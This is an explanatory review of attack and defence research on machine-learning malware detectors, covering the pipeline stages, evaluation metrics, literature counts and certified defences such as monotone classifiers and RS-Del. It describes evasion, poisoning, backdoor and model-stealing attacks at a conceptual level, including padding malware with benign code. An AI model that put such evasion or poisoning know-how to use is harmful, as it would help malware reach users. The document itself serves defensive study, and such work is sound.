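# Gaps in attack and defence research on machine-learning malware detection, stage by stage

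## The four stages of a machine-learning malware detector

Malware is software designed to harm the people who run it, such as trojans, spyware and ransomware. A malware detector classifies a file as malicious or benign. Older detectors search files for signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have taken from known malware, so they tend to miss new malware until somebody writes a signature for it. Machine-learning detectors derive a statistical rule from many labelled files and apply it to files that no analyst has seen.

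He, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, divide the life of a machine-learning malware detector into four stages: building a dataset of files, extracting features from them, creating a model, and deploying it. Other authors divide the process differently. *On building machine learning pipelines for Android malware detection* (2023), for example, treats extracting features and converting them into a form a model can read as separate steps. The four-stage version is useful in practice because each stage centres on something an attacker might reach. A Windows program and an Android app that sends text messages can illustrate how the stages work.

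### Stage 1: collecting and labelling files

Suppose a user uploads the Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024*, a public dataset of 3.2 million files from such uploads. For each day between September 2023 and December 2024, they listed files new to VirusTotal, fetched the scan results within 24 hours, and fetched them again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more products flagged it and those products had no known ties to one another, such as a shared scanning engine. They excluded files that met neither condition, as well as near-duplicates from the same week.

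The waiting period matters because antivirus products often detect malware late. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that enough products later flagged to count as malicious. Labelling these files on the first day would have marked them all as benign.

The Android app might come from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 22 million apps from Google Play and other markets. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) sampled 259,230 of its apps from 2014 to 2018. It labelled apps with no VirusTotal detections benign and those with four or more malicious, and excluded the "grayware" in between. It kept malware at about 10% of the sample because estimates of its real share among Android apps ranged from roughly 6% to 16%.

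Such labels come from a vote among antivirus products, and the vote can be wrong. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list inaccurate labels among ten common pitfalls and warn researchers not to remove uncertain files from test data, because the remaining files no longer resemble those a detector would process in use. Both datasets leave such files out. *TESSERACT* and *Dos and Don'ts* share four authors, so unawareness of the problem is an unlikely reason. Kan and colleagues argue that including these files could disadvantage detectors designed around a different labelling threshold. Scores on these datasets therefore measure performance on the clearer cases.

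### Stage 2: turning a file into numbers

A model works on lists of numbers, so a feature extractor has to convert each file into one. Static analysis does this by examining the file's structure and code without running it. Windows programs use the Portable Executable format. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes this format as consisting of headers with metadata and loading instructions, a table of sections, and the sections themselves, which hold the compiled code and other content. The extractor of Joyce and colleagues turns all this into 2,568 numbers. Some are simple, such as the file's size or the frequency of each byte value. Others record matches with 76 text patterns, details of the digital signature, or errors and warnings from parsing the file.

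An Android app arrives as a zipped archive. Its manifest lists the permissions the app requests, and a second file holds the compiled code. Drebin, a research detector that many later studies use as their target, reads both. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes how Drebin represents each app as a list of 1s and 0s. Each position in the list stands for a property an app might have, such as permission to send text messages or a call that reads the phone's identifier, and holds a 1 if the app has that property and a 0 if it doesn't. For the dataset of Kan and colleagues, the list had more than two million positions.

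Static analysis cannot examine code that a program downloads or decrypts only after it starts. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated and instrumented environment, and records its calls to the operating system, network traffic and changes to files. According to Ponte and colleagues, static models take fractions of a second per file, while dynamic ones often take several seconds. The record is also incomplete, because a sandbox stops after a set time, one run follows only one path through the program, and some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects a sandbox. Hybrid analysis combines static and dynamic features and takes longer still. Most research detectors use only static features, which He and colleagues attribute to their efficiency.

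### Stage 3: training a model

Drebin's model is a linear one. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and compares the total with zero:

f(x) = w·x + b, with the verdict "malware" if f(x) ≥ 0.

Here x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the constant. Training means choosing w and b to minimise

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the training apps and yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app. The sum penalises every app that falls on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, so that the model does not fit the peculiarities of its training apps, and C sets the balance between the two.

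For the Windows program, Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier trees. They trained on the first 52 weeks of files and tested on the last 12, so every test file was newer than the training data. Other features suit other models. Neural networks of the kind common in image recognition suit raw bytes, and networks designed for graphs suit maps of the calls between functions.

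### Stage 4: deployment and retraining

Drebin is light enough to run on a phone, where computing power is limited but data can stay on the device for privacy. A server can run a heavier model, and a vendor can also split the work between the phone and the server. Many commercial products run several detectors in sequence, starting with the checks that need the least computation.

After deployment, developers add newly confirmed malware to the file database and retrain the model, periodically or continuously. They do this because malware and benign software both change, which makes an older model less accurate. This problem is called concept drift. Files that reach the deployed detector in stage 4 may therefore return to stage 1 as training data.

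### Detection rates and false alarms

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Most models produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malware. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. The Windows model of Joyce and colleagues reached a true positive rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%.

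Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious. The F1 score combines it with recall as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Unlike the true and false positive rates, precision and F1 depend on how common malware is among the files scanned. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate scans 10,000 benign files and raises 100 false alarms. If the same batch also holds 10 malicious files, the detector can make at most 10 correct detections, so at least 10 of every 11 alarms are false. The table keeps the number of benign files fixed and varies the number of malicious files, assuming that the detector catches all the malware.

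| Benign files | Malicious files | False alarms | Highest possible precision | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 90.9% | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 99.0% | 0.995 |

The bottom row has the half-and-half mix of the *EMBER2024* test set, and the middle row is close to the mix in *TESSERACT*. An F1 score of 0.99 from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to performance on an office computer, where nearly every file is harmless. *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) uses recall at a 1% false positive rate for its realistic tests because users may abandon a detector that raises too many false alerts. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need an even lower rate, below 0.1%.

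The same model can also do well on average and badly on a particular group of files. Joyce and colleagues summarised precision and recall across all thresholds in one number, with 1 as a perfect score. Their model scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.57 when the 6,315 initially undetected files replaced the ordinary malware. Some of that fall occurred because malware was now rare in the test set. Rarity cannot explain all of it, because the model scored 0.90 in another test where malware was even rarer and came from families absent from the training data.

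### How attackers interfere

In evasion, an attacker changes a malicious file so that a trained model classifies it as benign. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong rule. A backdoor is a result of poisoning in which the model misclassifies files containing a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, but behaves normally on other files. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that analysis reveals less, without changing what the program does. Makers of legitimate software also use it to protect their code from copying. Model stealing means reconstructing a model, or a close imitation, from its responses to queries. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, and classes model stealing, which it calls model extraction, as a privacy attack.

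The seriousness of a successful attack depends on what the attacker had to know. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the dataset, the feature extractor and the model. One with limited knowledge has only some of these, such as the list of features but not the training files. An attacker with zero knowledge has none of them, but can still gather public benign software and, if a product returns its verdicts, test files against it. He et al. consider zero knowledge the usual situation in practice and add that queries cost money and raise the risk of discovery. Perfect knowledge is rare, but Demontis et al. test it because it gives an upper bound on the damage. A defence that withstands attackers with perfect knowledge has passed a harder test than one that faced only uninformed attackers.

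### Feature space and problem space

The feature space is the set of number lists that a model works on, and the problem space is the set of real files. A change that is easy to make to the numbers may be impossible to make to a real file.

To return to the Android app with invented numbers, Drebin gives it a score of 0.4, which means malware, and the permission to send text messages contributes 0.7 to that score. Changing the permission's entry from 1 to 0 lowers the score to −0.3, so the verdict becomes benign. To make the same change in the real app, the attacker would have to delete the permission from the manifest. Android would then stop the app from sending messages, which would make the malware harmless if that was its purpose. Demontis and colleagues rule out removing permissions in their experiments for this reason.

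Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe the difficulty formally in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A feature mapping φ turns each file z into a list of numbers x = φ(z). For software, φ generally has no inverse. Two apps with the same permissions and calls but differently ordered code get the same Drebin list, and many lists belong to no working app. Changing a real file also tends to alter entries the attacker did not mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They ask anyone who claims a problem-space attack to specify which changes to the file are available, how to confirm that it still does the same thing, whether it would look normal to a human analyst, and whether simple clean-up, such as deleting unused code, would undo the attack. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically,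 so in practice researchers check the second requirement with a set of tests.

An evasion rate measured only on altered lists of numbers shows a weakness in the model, but not whether anyone could build files that produce those numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues counted only about 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 on attacks against machine learning over six years, and many of those 40 worked only in the feature space.

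### What an attack damages

Information security traditionally distinguishes confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results stay correct) and availability (the system stays usable). He et al. apply these to the three components of a detector and to its verdict.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training data leak | Poisoned files enter the data | Corruption deprives developers of up-to-date malware data |
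| Feature extractor | The extraction method leaks | Obfuscation hides malicious features | A file blocks the analysis |
| Model | Its design or parameters leak | An attacker tampers with the model | Nothing specific beyond ordinary denial-of-service attacks |
| Verdict | Not applicable, since users normally see it | Malware passes as benign | False alarms make the detector impractical |

A company will switch off antivirus software that keeps blocking its payroll program, so the last cell includes false alarms even though a detector that raises them is still running.

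### Assigning an attack to a stage

Many attacks touch several stages. A poisoned file enters the dataset at stage 1, passes through the extractor, distorts the model during training, and causes harm at stage 4, when the deployed detector lets malware through. He and colleagues assign each attack to the earliest stage it affects, so poisoning counts as stage 1, because developers would rather remove a threat where it enters. Planting a file in the hope that developers will collect it for retraining is therefore also a stage 1 attack, even though the file first reaches a detector already in service.

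The rule is harder to apply to obfuscation and evasion, because obfuscated programs and programs altered to evade a model both reach a running detector and go through its feature extractor. He and colleagues put obfuscation at stage 2, because it defeats the analysis of the program, and evasion at stage 4, because it exploits the deployed model. Some attacks do both, and another reader could place them differently. A defence that acts during training belongs to stage 3 even if it is meant to limit the harm from poisoned files, so a stage without defences of its own may still get some protection from a later one.

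## What reviews of the literature count at each stage

He and colleagues sort published research into their four stages, and their review is the main source for the claim that some stages have attacks but no defences of their own. They started with papers published between 2019 and 2024 at four security conferences (IEEE S&P, ACM CCS, USENIX Security and NDSS) and in two journals (TDSC and TIFS), then searched those papers' reference lists for more. They applied five exclusion criteria from an earlier review of deep learning for Android malware and added a sixth to remove papers unrelated to the security of machine-learning detectors.

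Their overview table covers 59 "representative" proposals, 33 attacks and 26 defences. For each one they recorded the stage, year, malware format, assumed knowledge and security property at stake, as well as whether the code is public and whether its authors tested it in the real world. When they describe their method, they do not explain what made a paper representative or how many papers met their criteria.

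### Attacks and defences by stage

He and colleagues state the overall totals and the two zeros in their text. The other figures below come from a hand tally of their overview table. The tally matches the published totals, but a paper or two may be in the wrong row.

| Stage | Attacks | Defences | What the defences mostly counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the dataset | 6 | 0 | |
| 2. Extracting features | 7 | 8 | Obfuscation and packing |
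| 3. Creating the model | 0 | 13 | Evasion, which arrives at stage 4 |
| 4. Deploying the model | 20 | 5 | Evasion and concept drift |
| Total | 33 | 26 | |

Stage 4 has four attacks for every defence. Much of this apparent shortage of defences comes from counting each attack at the stage it touches first and each defence at the stage where developers apply it. Demontis and colleagues, for example, built a version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The altered files arrive at stage 4, but the defence counts at stage 3 because it is a way of training the model.

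Stages 3 and 4 together have 20 attacks and 18 defences. This comparison probably makes defence research look stronger than it is. The 18 defences include methods for detecting concept drift, which happens without any attacker, and the 20 attacks include model stealing, against which He and colleagues found no specialised defence. The combined count is still a better guide to the state of research on evasion than the stage 4 row alone.

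The counts also depend on which papers are chosen as "representative", so a difference of two or three papers between cells means very little. He and colleagues cite about two dozen defences in their discussion of feature extraction, three times as many as the table has for stage 2. They also cite about two dozen for stage 3, twice the number in the table. For stage 4 they cite nearly 40 attacks and six defences, which would make the ratio more than six to one.

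### Confidentiality, open code and real-world tests

Most of the 59 proposals concern the integrity of the verdict, meaning whether malware passes as benign. He and colleagues call confidentiality "systematically underrepresented". Researchers have shown that attackers can reconstruct an antivirus product's signatures, detection logic or model, but He and colleagues found no defence in the malware field that protects a model's confidentiality. One missing defence they mention is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any single training file.

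They also complain that many of the proposals have no public code, though they give no percentage in their text. To study how poisoning and evasion interact, they rebuilt a published backdoor attack with the help of its authors' code and settings. When a proposal has no code, a sceptical reader has to reconstruct the method from its description, and a failed replication may only mean that the reconstruction was wrong.

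Some researchers tried their attacks on commercial antivirus engines, but He and colleagues found no defence that had undergone real-world evaluation. That finding depends on what counts as real-world. For example, they discuss Happer, a tool that recovers the hidden code of packed Android apps. Its developers tested it on real phones with 12 commercial packing products and more than 24,000 real apps. These tests don't show how well a detector would perform for ordinary users if Happer unpacked the apps first, which seems to be the kind of evidence that He and colleagues found missing.

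### The two empty cells

He and colleagues write that no stage 1 defence operates on the dataset itself. Yet in the same discussion they describe a method by Qi and colleagues (2023) that finds poisoned samples in a training dataset, and they report that it worked against a backdoor attack on Windows malware detectors. They say a stage 1 defence should remove such samples, but they don't explain why they don't count this method. It may be because the method requires training an extra model, which could place it at stage 3, or because it is a general method for backdoors that was also tested on malware detectors.

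KuafuDet, an Android detector from 2018, is another candidate for stage 1. The review by He and colleagues puts it at stage 3, among robust model architectures, although the paper that introduced it has "poisoning attacks and defenses" in its title. KuafuDet looks for suspicious files that the detector has passed as benign and relabels them before the next round of training. Relabelling changes the dataset, so a reviewer who sorted defences by what they change could move KuafuDet to stage 1, which would fill the empty cell.

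"No defence" is therefore too strong. It is safer to conclude that the review contains few defences designed to clean a malware dataset, and that those borrowed from other fields have done poorly. According to He and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried ten borrowed backdoor defences against their own attack on malware detectors and found the results unsatisfactory, which is better evidence of a gap than a count of zero in a table.

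The other empty cell, attacks at stage 3, is also due partly to a preference for work specialised in malware. He and colleagues accept that a dishonest contributor to a machine-learning library, or a dishonest hardware supplier, could tamper with a model during training. Researchers in other fields have demonstrated attacks at this stage, including on image models, but He and colleagues found none designed for malware detectors. A malware detector built with a compromised library could still inherit its faults, so the zero does not mean that the stage is safe. The cell is also empty partly because the placement rule assigns poisoning to stage 1.

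### Reviews organised by threat model or file format

Earlier reviewers mostly sorted the same literature in other ways. In *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) organised it by assumptions, attacks, defences and security properties. They describe the attacker's knowledge in more detail than the division into perfect, limited and zero knowledge does. They define five attributes of a detector that the defender controls, and use a₁ to a₅ for the degree to which the attacker knows each one. They also define four attributes that the attacker controls and the defender may know to some degree.

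They then arrange attacks and defences in partial orders, which rank some pairs and leave others unranked. Suppose one attacker knows the detector's features but not its training files, and another knows the training files but not the features. A single label of "limited knowledge" would cover both, but neither is better informed, and a defence that stops one may still fail against the other.

This arrangement led Li and colleagues to conclusions that a count per stage could not produce. They studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares a file against a substitute model and then tries it on the real target. They found that knowing the defender's feature set is critical to these attacks, so they recommend keeping it secret, for instance by randomising it. They also found that removing or filtering suspicious files works against attackers with little or partial knowledge but not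 against those with full knowledge. The stage-based table records the attacker's assumed knowledge for each proposal, but a count per stage omits it.

Li and colleagues recognise two main kinds of attack, poisoning during training and evasion afterwards. Their scheme has no separate category for obfuscation that defeats the feature extractor, although this accounts for most of stage 2 in the later review. The scheme also doesn't show where a developer should put each defence. Judging by its name, "sanitizing examples", one of the eight defence techniques, could mean either cleaning the training data or screening files before the model classifies them.

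The two reviews nevertheless found the same shortage. Li and colleagues found much more research on evasion than on poisoning, and little on attacks against availability. Five years later, He and colleagues could cite only one poisoning attack meant to degrade a malware system's general performance. That attack, from 2014, targeted clustering, which groups similar malware together, rather than a detector's choice between malicious and benign. He and colleagues knew the earlier survey, so the two reviews are not fully independent. But they sorted the papers differently, so the shortage is unlikely to be a product of the four stages.

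Other reviews cover only one file format. Ling and colleagues (2023) surveyed attacks on detectors for Windows programs, and Maiorca and colleagues reviewed attacks on PDF malware detectors, which Li and colleagues name as the review closest to their own. He and colleagues rightly object that such surveys often cover evasion alone and miss the connections between stages. But the entries in a single-format review all apply to the same kind of detector. Stage 2 in He and colleagues' review, by contrast, includes some unpacking tools that rely on Intel processors and others that rely on the ARM chips in phones. A company that protects phones cannot use the Intel tools, so it has fewer defences available than the stage's total.

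Dividing the table by format would leave too few papers per cell on average. Four stages, two columns and three formats (Windows, Android and PDF) make 24 cells for 59 papers, or fewer than three each, so some cells would probably be empty by chance.

Reviewers also choose how many stages to use. *A Malware Classification Survey on Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2023) had already used a five-phase framework for both attacks and defences, with training and validation together in the fourth phase. Different boundaries between stages would move papers between cells, which might fill an empty cell or leave another one empty.

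### Why a cell may be empty or full

The most worrying explanation for an empty cell is that researchers have neglected a real risk. He and colleagues favour this explanation for stage 1, and the poor results of borrowed defences support it.

The attack may also be less practical than it looks. The published backdoor attacks succeed with very few poisoned files, but He and colleagues point out that these results come from randomly split datasets, which mix old and new files in both the training and test sets. In practice, a developer trains a detector on existing files and then uses it to scan newer ones. He and colleagues suspect that this difference could affect the attacks and ask researchers to investigate it. The stage 1 attacks also assume at least partial knowledge of the detector, whereas He and colleagues think that attackers usually have none. If the attacks are much weaker under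 realistic conditions, the missing defences will matter less.

A cell can stay empty because the problem is hard. Li and colleagues observe that an effective defence often requires the defender to know which changes an attacker can make to a file, and defenders seldom have that information. Researchers may have tried to build a defence and published nothing because it failed, and neither review could count such attempts.

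Alternatively, the reviewers may have missed some papers. He and colleagues followed reference lists, which lead to earlier work, so they would find a recent defence from a machine-learning conference or a smaller journal only if a later paper in their collection cited it. Their starting papers also stop at 2024, so *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), which concerns detectors that keep taking in new malware, came too late for their count.

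Full cells need the same caution, because each paper counts as one regardless of how well its method works. MaskDroid, an Android detector that He and colleagues discuss among the feature-extraction defences, only reduced the success rate of attackers with full knowledge from 41.5% to 32%. He and colleagues also conclude that defences based on maps of the calls between functions are no longer robust, because newer attacks can manipulate those maps. Several of the defences they cite for stage 2 rely on such maps.

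A method that a review classifies under one purpose can also serve another. He and colleagues write that no defence can recognise an evasive file from a single query, without a history of earlier ones. But in their own experiment, a tool they had classified under concept drift detection, which examines files one at a time, flagged many of the evasive files they gave it.

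## What can be proved about detectors under attack

A defence that stops every attack its designers try may fail against the next one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, note that researchers defeated six of the nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference months before the event, and another thirteen defences soon afterwards. A certificate can rule out such failures for a limited set of attacks. It is a proof that no change to a file within a stated limit can alter the model's classification, however much the attacker knows about the model. It helps only if real attacks stay within that limit, so its value depends on what an attacker can do to a real file.

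### Which changes a proof has to cover

Pierazzi and colleagues turn their four requirements for a problem-space attack (available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing) into formal constraints. The attacker applies a sequence of changes T to a malicious file z to produce a new file T(z). Robustness to preprocessing, for example, means that A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up operation A the defender might run.

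Suppose the attacker wants to move a file's features from x to x + δ by adding a call. The call needs valid parameters and the code it depends on, and the feature extractor may record these too. The altered file therefore ends up at

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side-effect features. They can raise or lower the malware score, and for software the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

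Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when an attack exists. Let Ω be the set of feature changes that the four constraints permit. An attack on the real file can succeed only if the model classifies x + δ as benign for some δ in Ω. This condition is also sufficient if the attacker can produce every change in Ω exactly, with no side effects. Attackers can do this with images, because they can set each pixel separately, but usually can't with programs.

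A defender can use the contrapositive of the first theorem. If no change in Ω alters the verdict, no real file that meets the constraints can evade the model. This guarantee requires Ω to include every feature change that a real file can undergo, including side effects.

Research on images usually limits the attacker by a norm, a measure of the size of δ. For Drebin's lists of 1s and 0s, this limit caps the number of entries that may change. The cap matches real apps poorly. It allows lists that no working malware could have, such as one without a permission the malware needs. It also excludes lists that an attacker can easily produce, because copying one piece of code from a benign app can add many features at once.

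Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated the second problem on the version of Drebin that Demontis and colleagues had hardened by spreading its weights. Evading this version takes more than 50 added features on average, so a test with a cap of 20, the limit in an earlier study by Grosse and colleagues, could make it look very safe. Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge and inserted code from benign apps into malware. Every app they built evaded its target, whether that was the ordinary or the hardened detector. The apps that evaded the hardened detector differed little from those that evaded the ordinary one in size and similar statistics, so the need for extra features barely hindered the attacker. The 100% success rate excludes apps on which their program-analysis software crashed, but the defence didn't cause those crashes.

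### Monotone classifiers

Attackers who alter malware mostly add content, because removing code might break the program. A monotone classifier is one whose malware score never falls when a file gains a feature. If S is the set of features in a file and o is any set of additions, then

f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S).

Additions cannot cause evasion. If the detector flags the original file, then f(S) ≥ 0, so f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S) ≥ 0, and the detector flags the altered file too. The proof holds however much the attacker adds or knows, even with side-effect features, provided that they are also additions.

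A linear model such as Drebin's is monotone if none of its weights is negative. An invented example has a constant of −0.6 and three weighted features: sending text messages (0.7), reading the phone's identifier (0.4) and containing a popular maps library (−0.8). The monotone version is the same except that the maps library has a weight of 0.

| App | Features found | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
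|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Texts, identifier | 0.5, malware | 0.5, malware |
| The same malware with the maps library added | Texts, identifier, maps | −0.3, benign | 0.5, malware |
| The same malware with its text-message code hidden | Identifier | −0.2, benign | −0.2, benign |
| An honest messaging app | Texts, identifier, maps | −0.3, benign | 0.5, malware |

Monotonicity prevents the attack in the second row. The proof doesn't cover the third row, because the attacker has made a feature disappear. Packing or other obfuscation can do this without deleting the text-message code, by hiding it from static analysis while the program still works.

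In the last row, the monotone model raises a false alarm. The honest app and the disguised malware have identical features, so any model that uses only these three features must give them the same verdict. The ordinary model clears both and the monotone model flags both. In general, a monotone model can't use a feature as evidence that an app is harmless, because an attacker could add that feature. This restriction can considerably reduce accuracy. Incer and colleagues (2018) built a monotone detector for Windows programs and reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%. Pierazzi and colleagues add that it had many false positives and that choosing suitable features by hand takes time.

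They also raise the possibility, which the proof doesn't address, that an attacker could add a small amount of malicious code to a benign app instead of adding benign code to malware. Monotonicity guarantees only that the modified app scores at least as high as the original, so the detector could still miss it if the original score was low and the malicious code adds little.

### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

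Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to make a monotone Android detector more accurate. Their detector, MalSets, uses the same kind of features as Drebin, but as text strings. They treat detection as multiple-instance learning, in which each training label applies to a whole collection of items and a collection counts as positive if at least one item in it is positive. Here the collection is the app and the items are its features. MalSets computes a score in four steps:

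1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each feature string into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network turns each of these lists into a list of 200 numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value among all the app's features.
4. A linear model with non-negative weights combines the 200 values into a malware score.

Step 3 produces r(S) from the feature set S. When an attacker adds features o, each value in r(S ∪ o) is the larger of the corresponding values in r(S) and r(o), so no value can fall. With non-negative weights in step 4, raising these values can't lower the score, so the detector as a whole is monotone.

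The advantage of this design is that only step 4 needs a constraint. In an ordinary neural network on Drebin features, the first layer adds up the contributions of all features, so benign ones can cancel malicious ones before the last layer. When Herzog and colleagues forbade negative weights in only the last layer of such a network, an attacker with perfect knowledge still evaded it every time. Forbidding them in every layer stopped the attack but cut the F1 score from 37.5 to 13.1 out of 100.

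The text encoder also helps with features that first appear after training. Most Drebin-style detectors use a fixed list of features and ignore all others. In Herzog and colleagues' dataset, 85% of the distinct strings from the test period never occurred in the training year. Letting MalSets use all strings instead of a fixed list of 10,000 raised its F1 score from 35.0 to 38.4.

Each detector was trained on Google Play apps from 2021, then tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024 and updated with 400 newly labelled apps a month. About one app in ten was malware. The table compares each monotone detector with a similar one without the constraint.

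| Type of detector | F1 without the constraint | F1 with it | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |

Herzog and colleagues then ran five additive attacks, each able to add up to 100 fragments of benign code to an app. None evaded MalSets. The best-informed attack made the version without the constraint misclassify 96.5% of the malware it had previously detected. The proof already implied that additive attacks would fail against MalSets, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the design correctly. It didn't test removal or obfuscation, which Herzog and colleagues placed outside their threat model.

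MalSets still loses almost ten points of F1 when nobody attacks. Herzog and colleagues also tested an attacker who alters all the malware, with the altered apps entering the monthly updates. The unconstrained version's F1 then fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being chosen for labelling, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. On these figures, the constraint improves overall performance only if attackers alter a large share of the malware. A defender who expects a few determined attackers might still accept the loss, because they care more about missing a single malicious file than about average performance.

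The overlap between malware and benign apps limits any monotone detector. If a benign app has every feature of a piece of malware, the detector must score it at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues seem to measure this overlap, reporting 32% of malware for the fixed list of 10,000 features and 3% for the open vocabulary. If so, much of the overlap arises because the fixed list leaves out features, and a richer description of each app could reduce it further. Neither version prevents poisoning, because an attacker could add malicious-looking features to benign training files.

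### Random deletion and majority voting

Monotonicity suits features that are either present or absent, but not models that read raw bytes, because an attacker can replace one byte value with another. RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues, protects these models against attacks within a limited edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another.

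1. Make a copy of the file and delete each byte with probability p, independently of the others. With p = 99.5%, about one byte in 200 survives.
2. Classify the shortened copy with a model trained on files shortened in the same way. Huang and colleagues used MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 copies and take the majority verdict.
4. Classify another 4,000 copies and calculate a lower bound μ on the true share of copies that support the verdict, at 95% confidence.
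5. Calculate from μ how many edits the verdict can withstand. If μ is too low, the detector abstains.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker replaces r bytes of a malicious file. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them. What remains is then a copy that the original file could equally well have produced, and the attacker has gained nothing. The attacker can influence only the other copies, whose share is 1 − pʳ. Even if every one of them switches to "benign", the share of votes for "malware" is still at least

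μ − (1 − pʳ).

The verdict is safe as long as this is at least one half, which means that

r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p.

With p = 99.5%, the formula certifies 138 bytes if the vote is unanimous and 101 if μ is 0.9. Huang and colleagues use a similar argument for insertions and deletions, based on the longest sequence of bytes that the original and altered files share. This is why deleting bytes can protect against all three kinds of edit.

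The certificate holds against an attacker with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power, apart from the 5% risk that μ is an overestimate. It also covers edits that would break the program, so its Ω, in the terms of Pierazzi and colleagues, is deliberately too large. Huang and colleagues point out that this does no harm, since it only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary.

With 99.5% of bytes deleted, RS-Del had a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of the test files, the verdict was correct and no edit of up to 128 bytes could change it. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for MalConv without the defence. Huang and colleagues ran a set of industry detection rules on a sample of Windows programs and found that 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules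 with an edit smaller than the certified distance.

Those results come from a dataset whose benign files all came from one Windows 7 installation, which may have made them easy to recognise. On a second dataset, from VirusTotal, deleting 99% of bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%, and the median certificate covered only 68 bytes. Certification was also slow, taking about 500 hours for the VirusTotal test set of nearly 28,000 files, or roughly a minute per file, although Huang and colleagues had not optimised their software. The undefended model processed the whole set in four minutes.

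Huang and colleagues extended the method in two ways. Attackers have little reason to make benign files look malicious, so a defender can require fewer votes for a verdict of "malware" and more for "benign". In one setting, this raised the median certificate for malicious files from 137 bytes to 578 and lowered it for benign files from 137 to 10, with almost no change in error rates. The method can also delete whole machine instructions instead of bytes. The certificate is then measured in changed instructions, each of which may be several bytes long.

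### Voting over chunks of a file

Saha and colleagues (2024) divide a file into fixed-size chunks, classify each chunk separately and combine the votes. The method needs no random sampling, because a change within one chunk can affect only that chunk's vote.

Suppose 15 of a file's 20 chunks vote for malware and 5 for benign. If the attacker alters four chunks, at worst all four votes change from malware to benign, leaving 11 votes to 9. Altering a fifth could make it 10 to 10, and the outcome then depends on how the detector treats ties. In general, with *a* votes for malware and *b* for benign, malware keeps its majority as long as the attacker alters fewer than (*a* − *b*)/2 chunks.

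The number of bytes this protects depends on where they are. If each chunk holds 50,000 bytes, a continuous block of 150,000 bytes can touch at most four chunks, so an attacker could overwrite all of it without changing the verdict. But the proof doesn't cover changes to five single bytes in five different chunks. RS-Del certifies far fewer bytes, but they can be anywhere in the file.

The count also assumes that everything else stays in place. A single byte inserted near the start of the file shifts all the later content, so nearly every chunk changes and the guarantee no longer holds. Huang and colleagues raise this objection, noting that few studies of malware evasion assume in-place changes and that many published attacks get around the limit. Appended content can also erase the majority in a simple vote without a fixed file length, since ten new chunks that all vote "benign" would turn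 15 to 5 into 15 to 15. Saha and colleagues avoid this by padding or trimming every file to one length, but their detector then ignores whatever lies beyond the cut.

### Verified training on PDF files

The objects in a PDF file, such as pages, fonts and scripts, form a tree. Chen and colleagues (2020) trained PDF malware detectors to withstand the insertion and deletion of subtrees, such as pages copied from a benign document. They specified these changes in advance and bounded their effect on the model with a method from computer vision.

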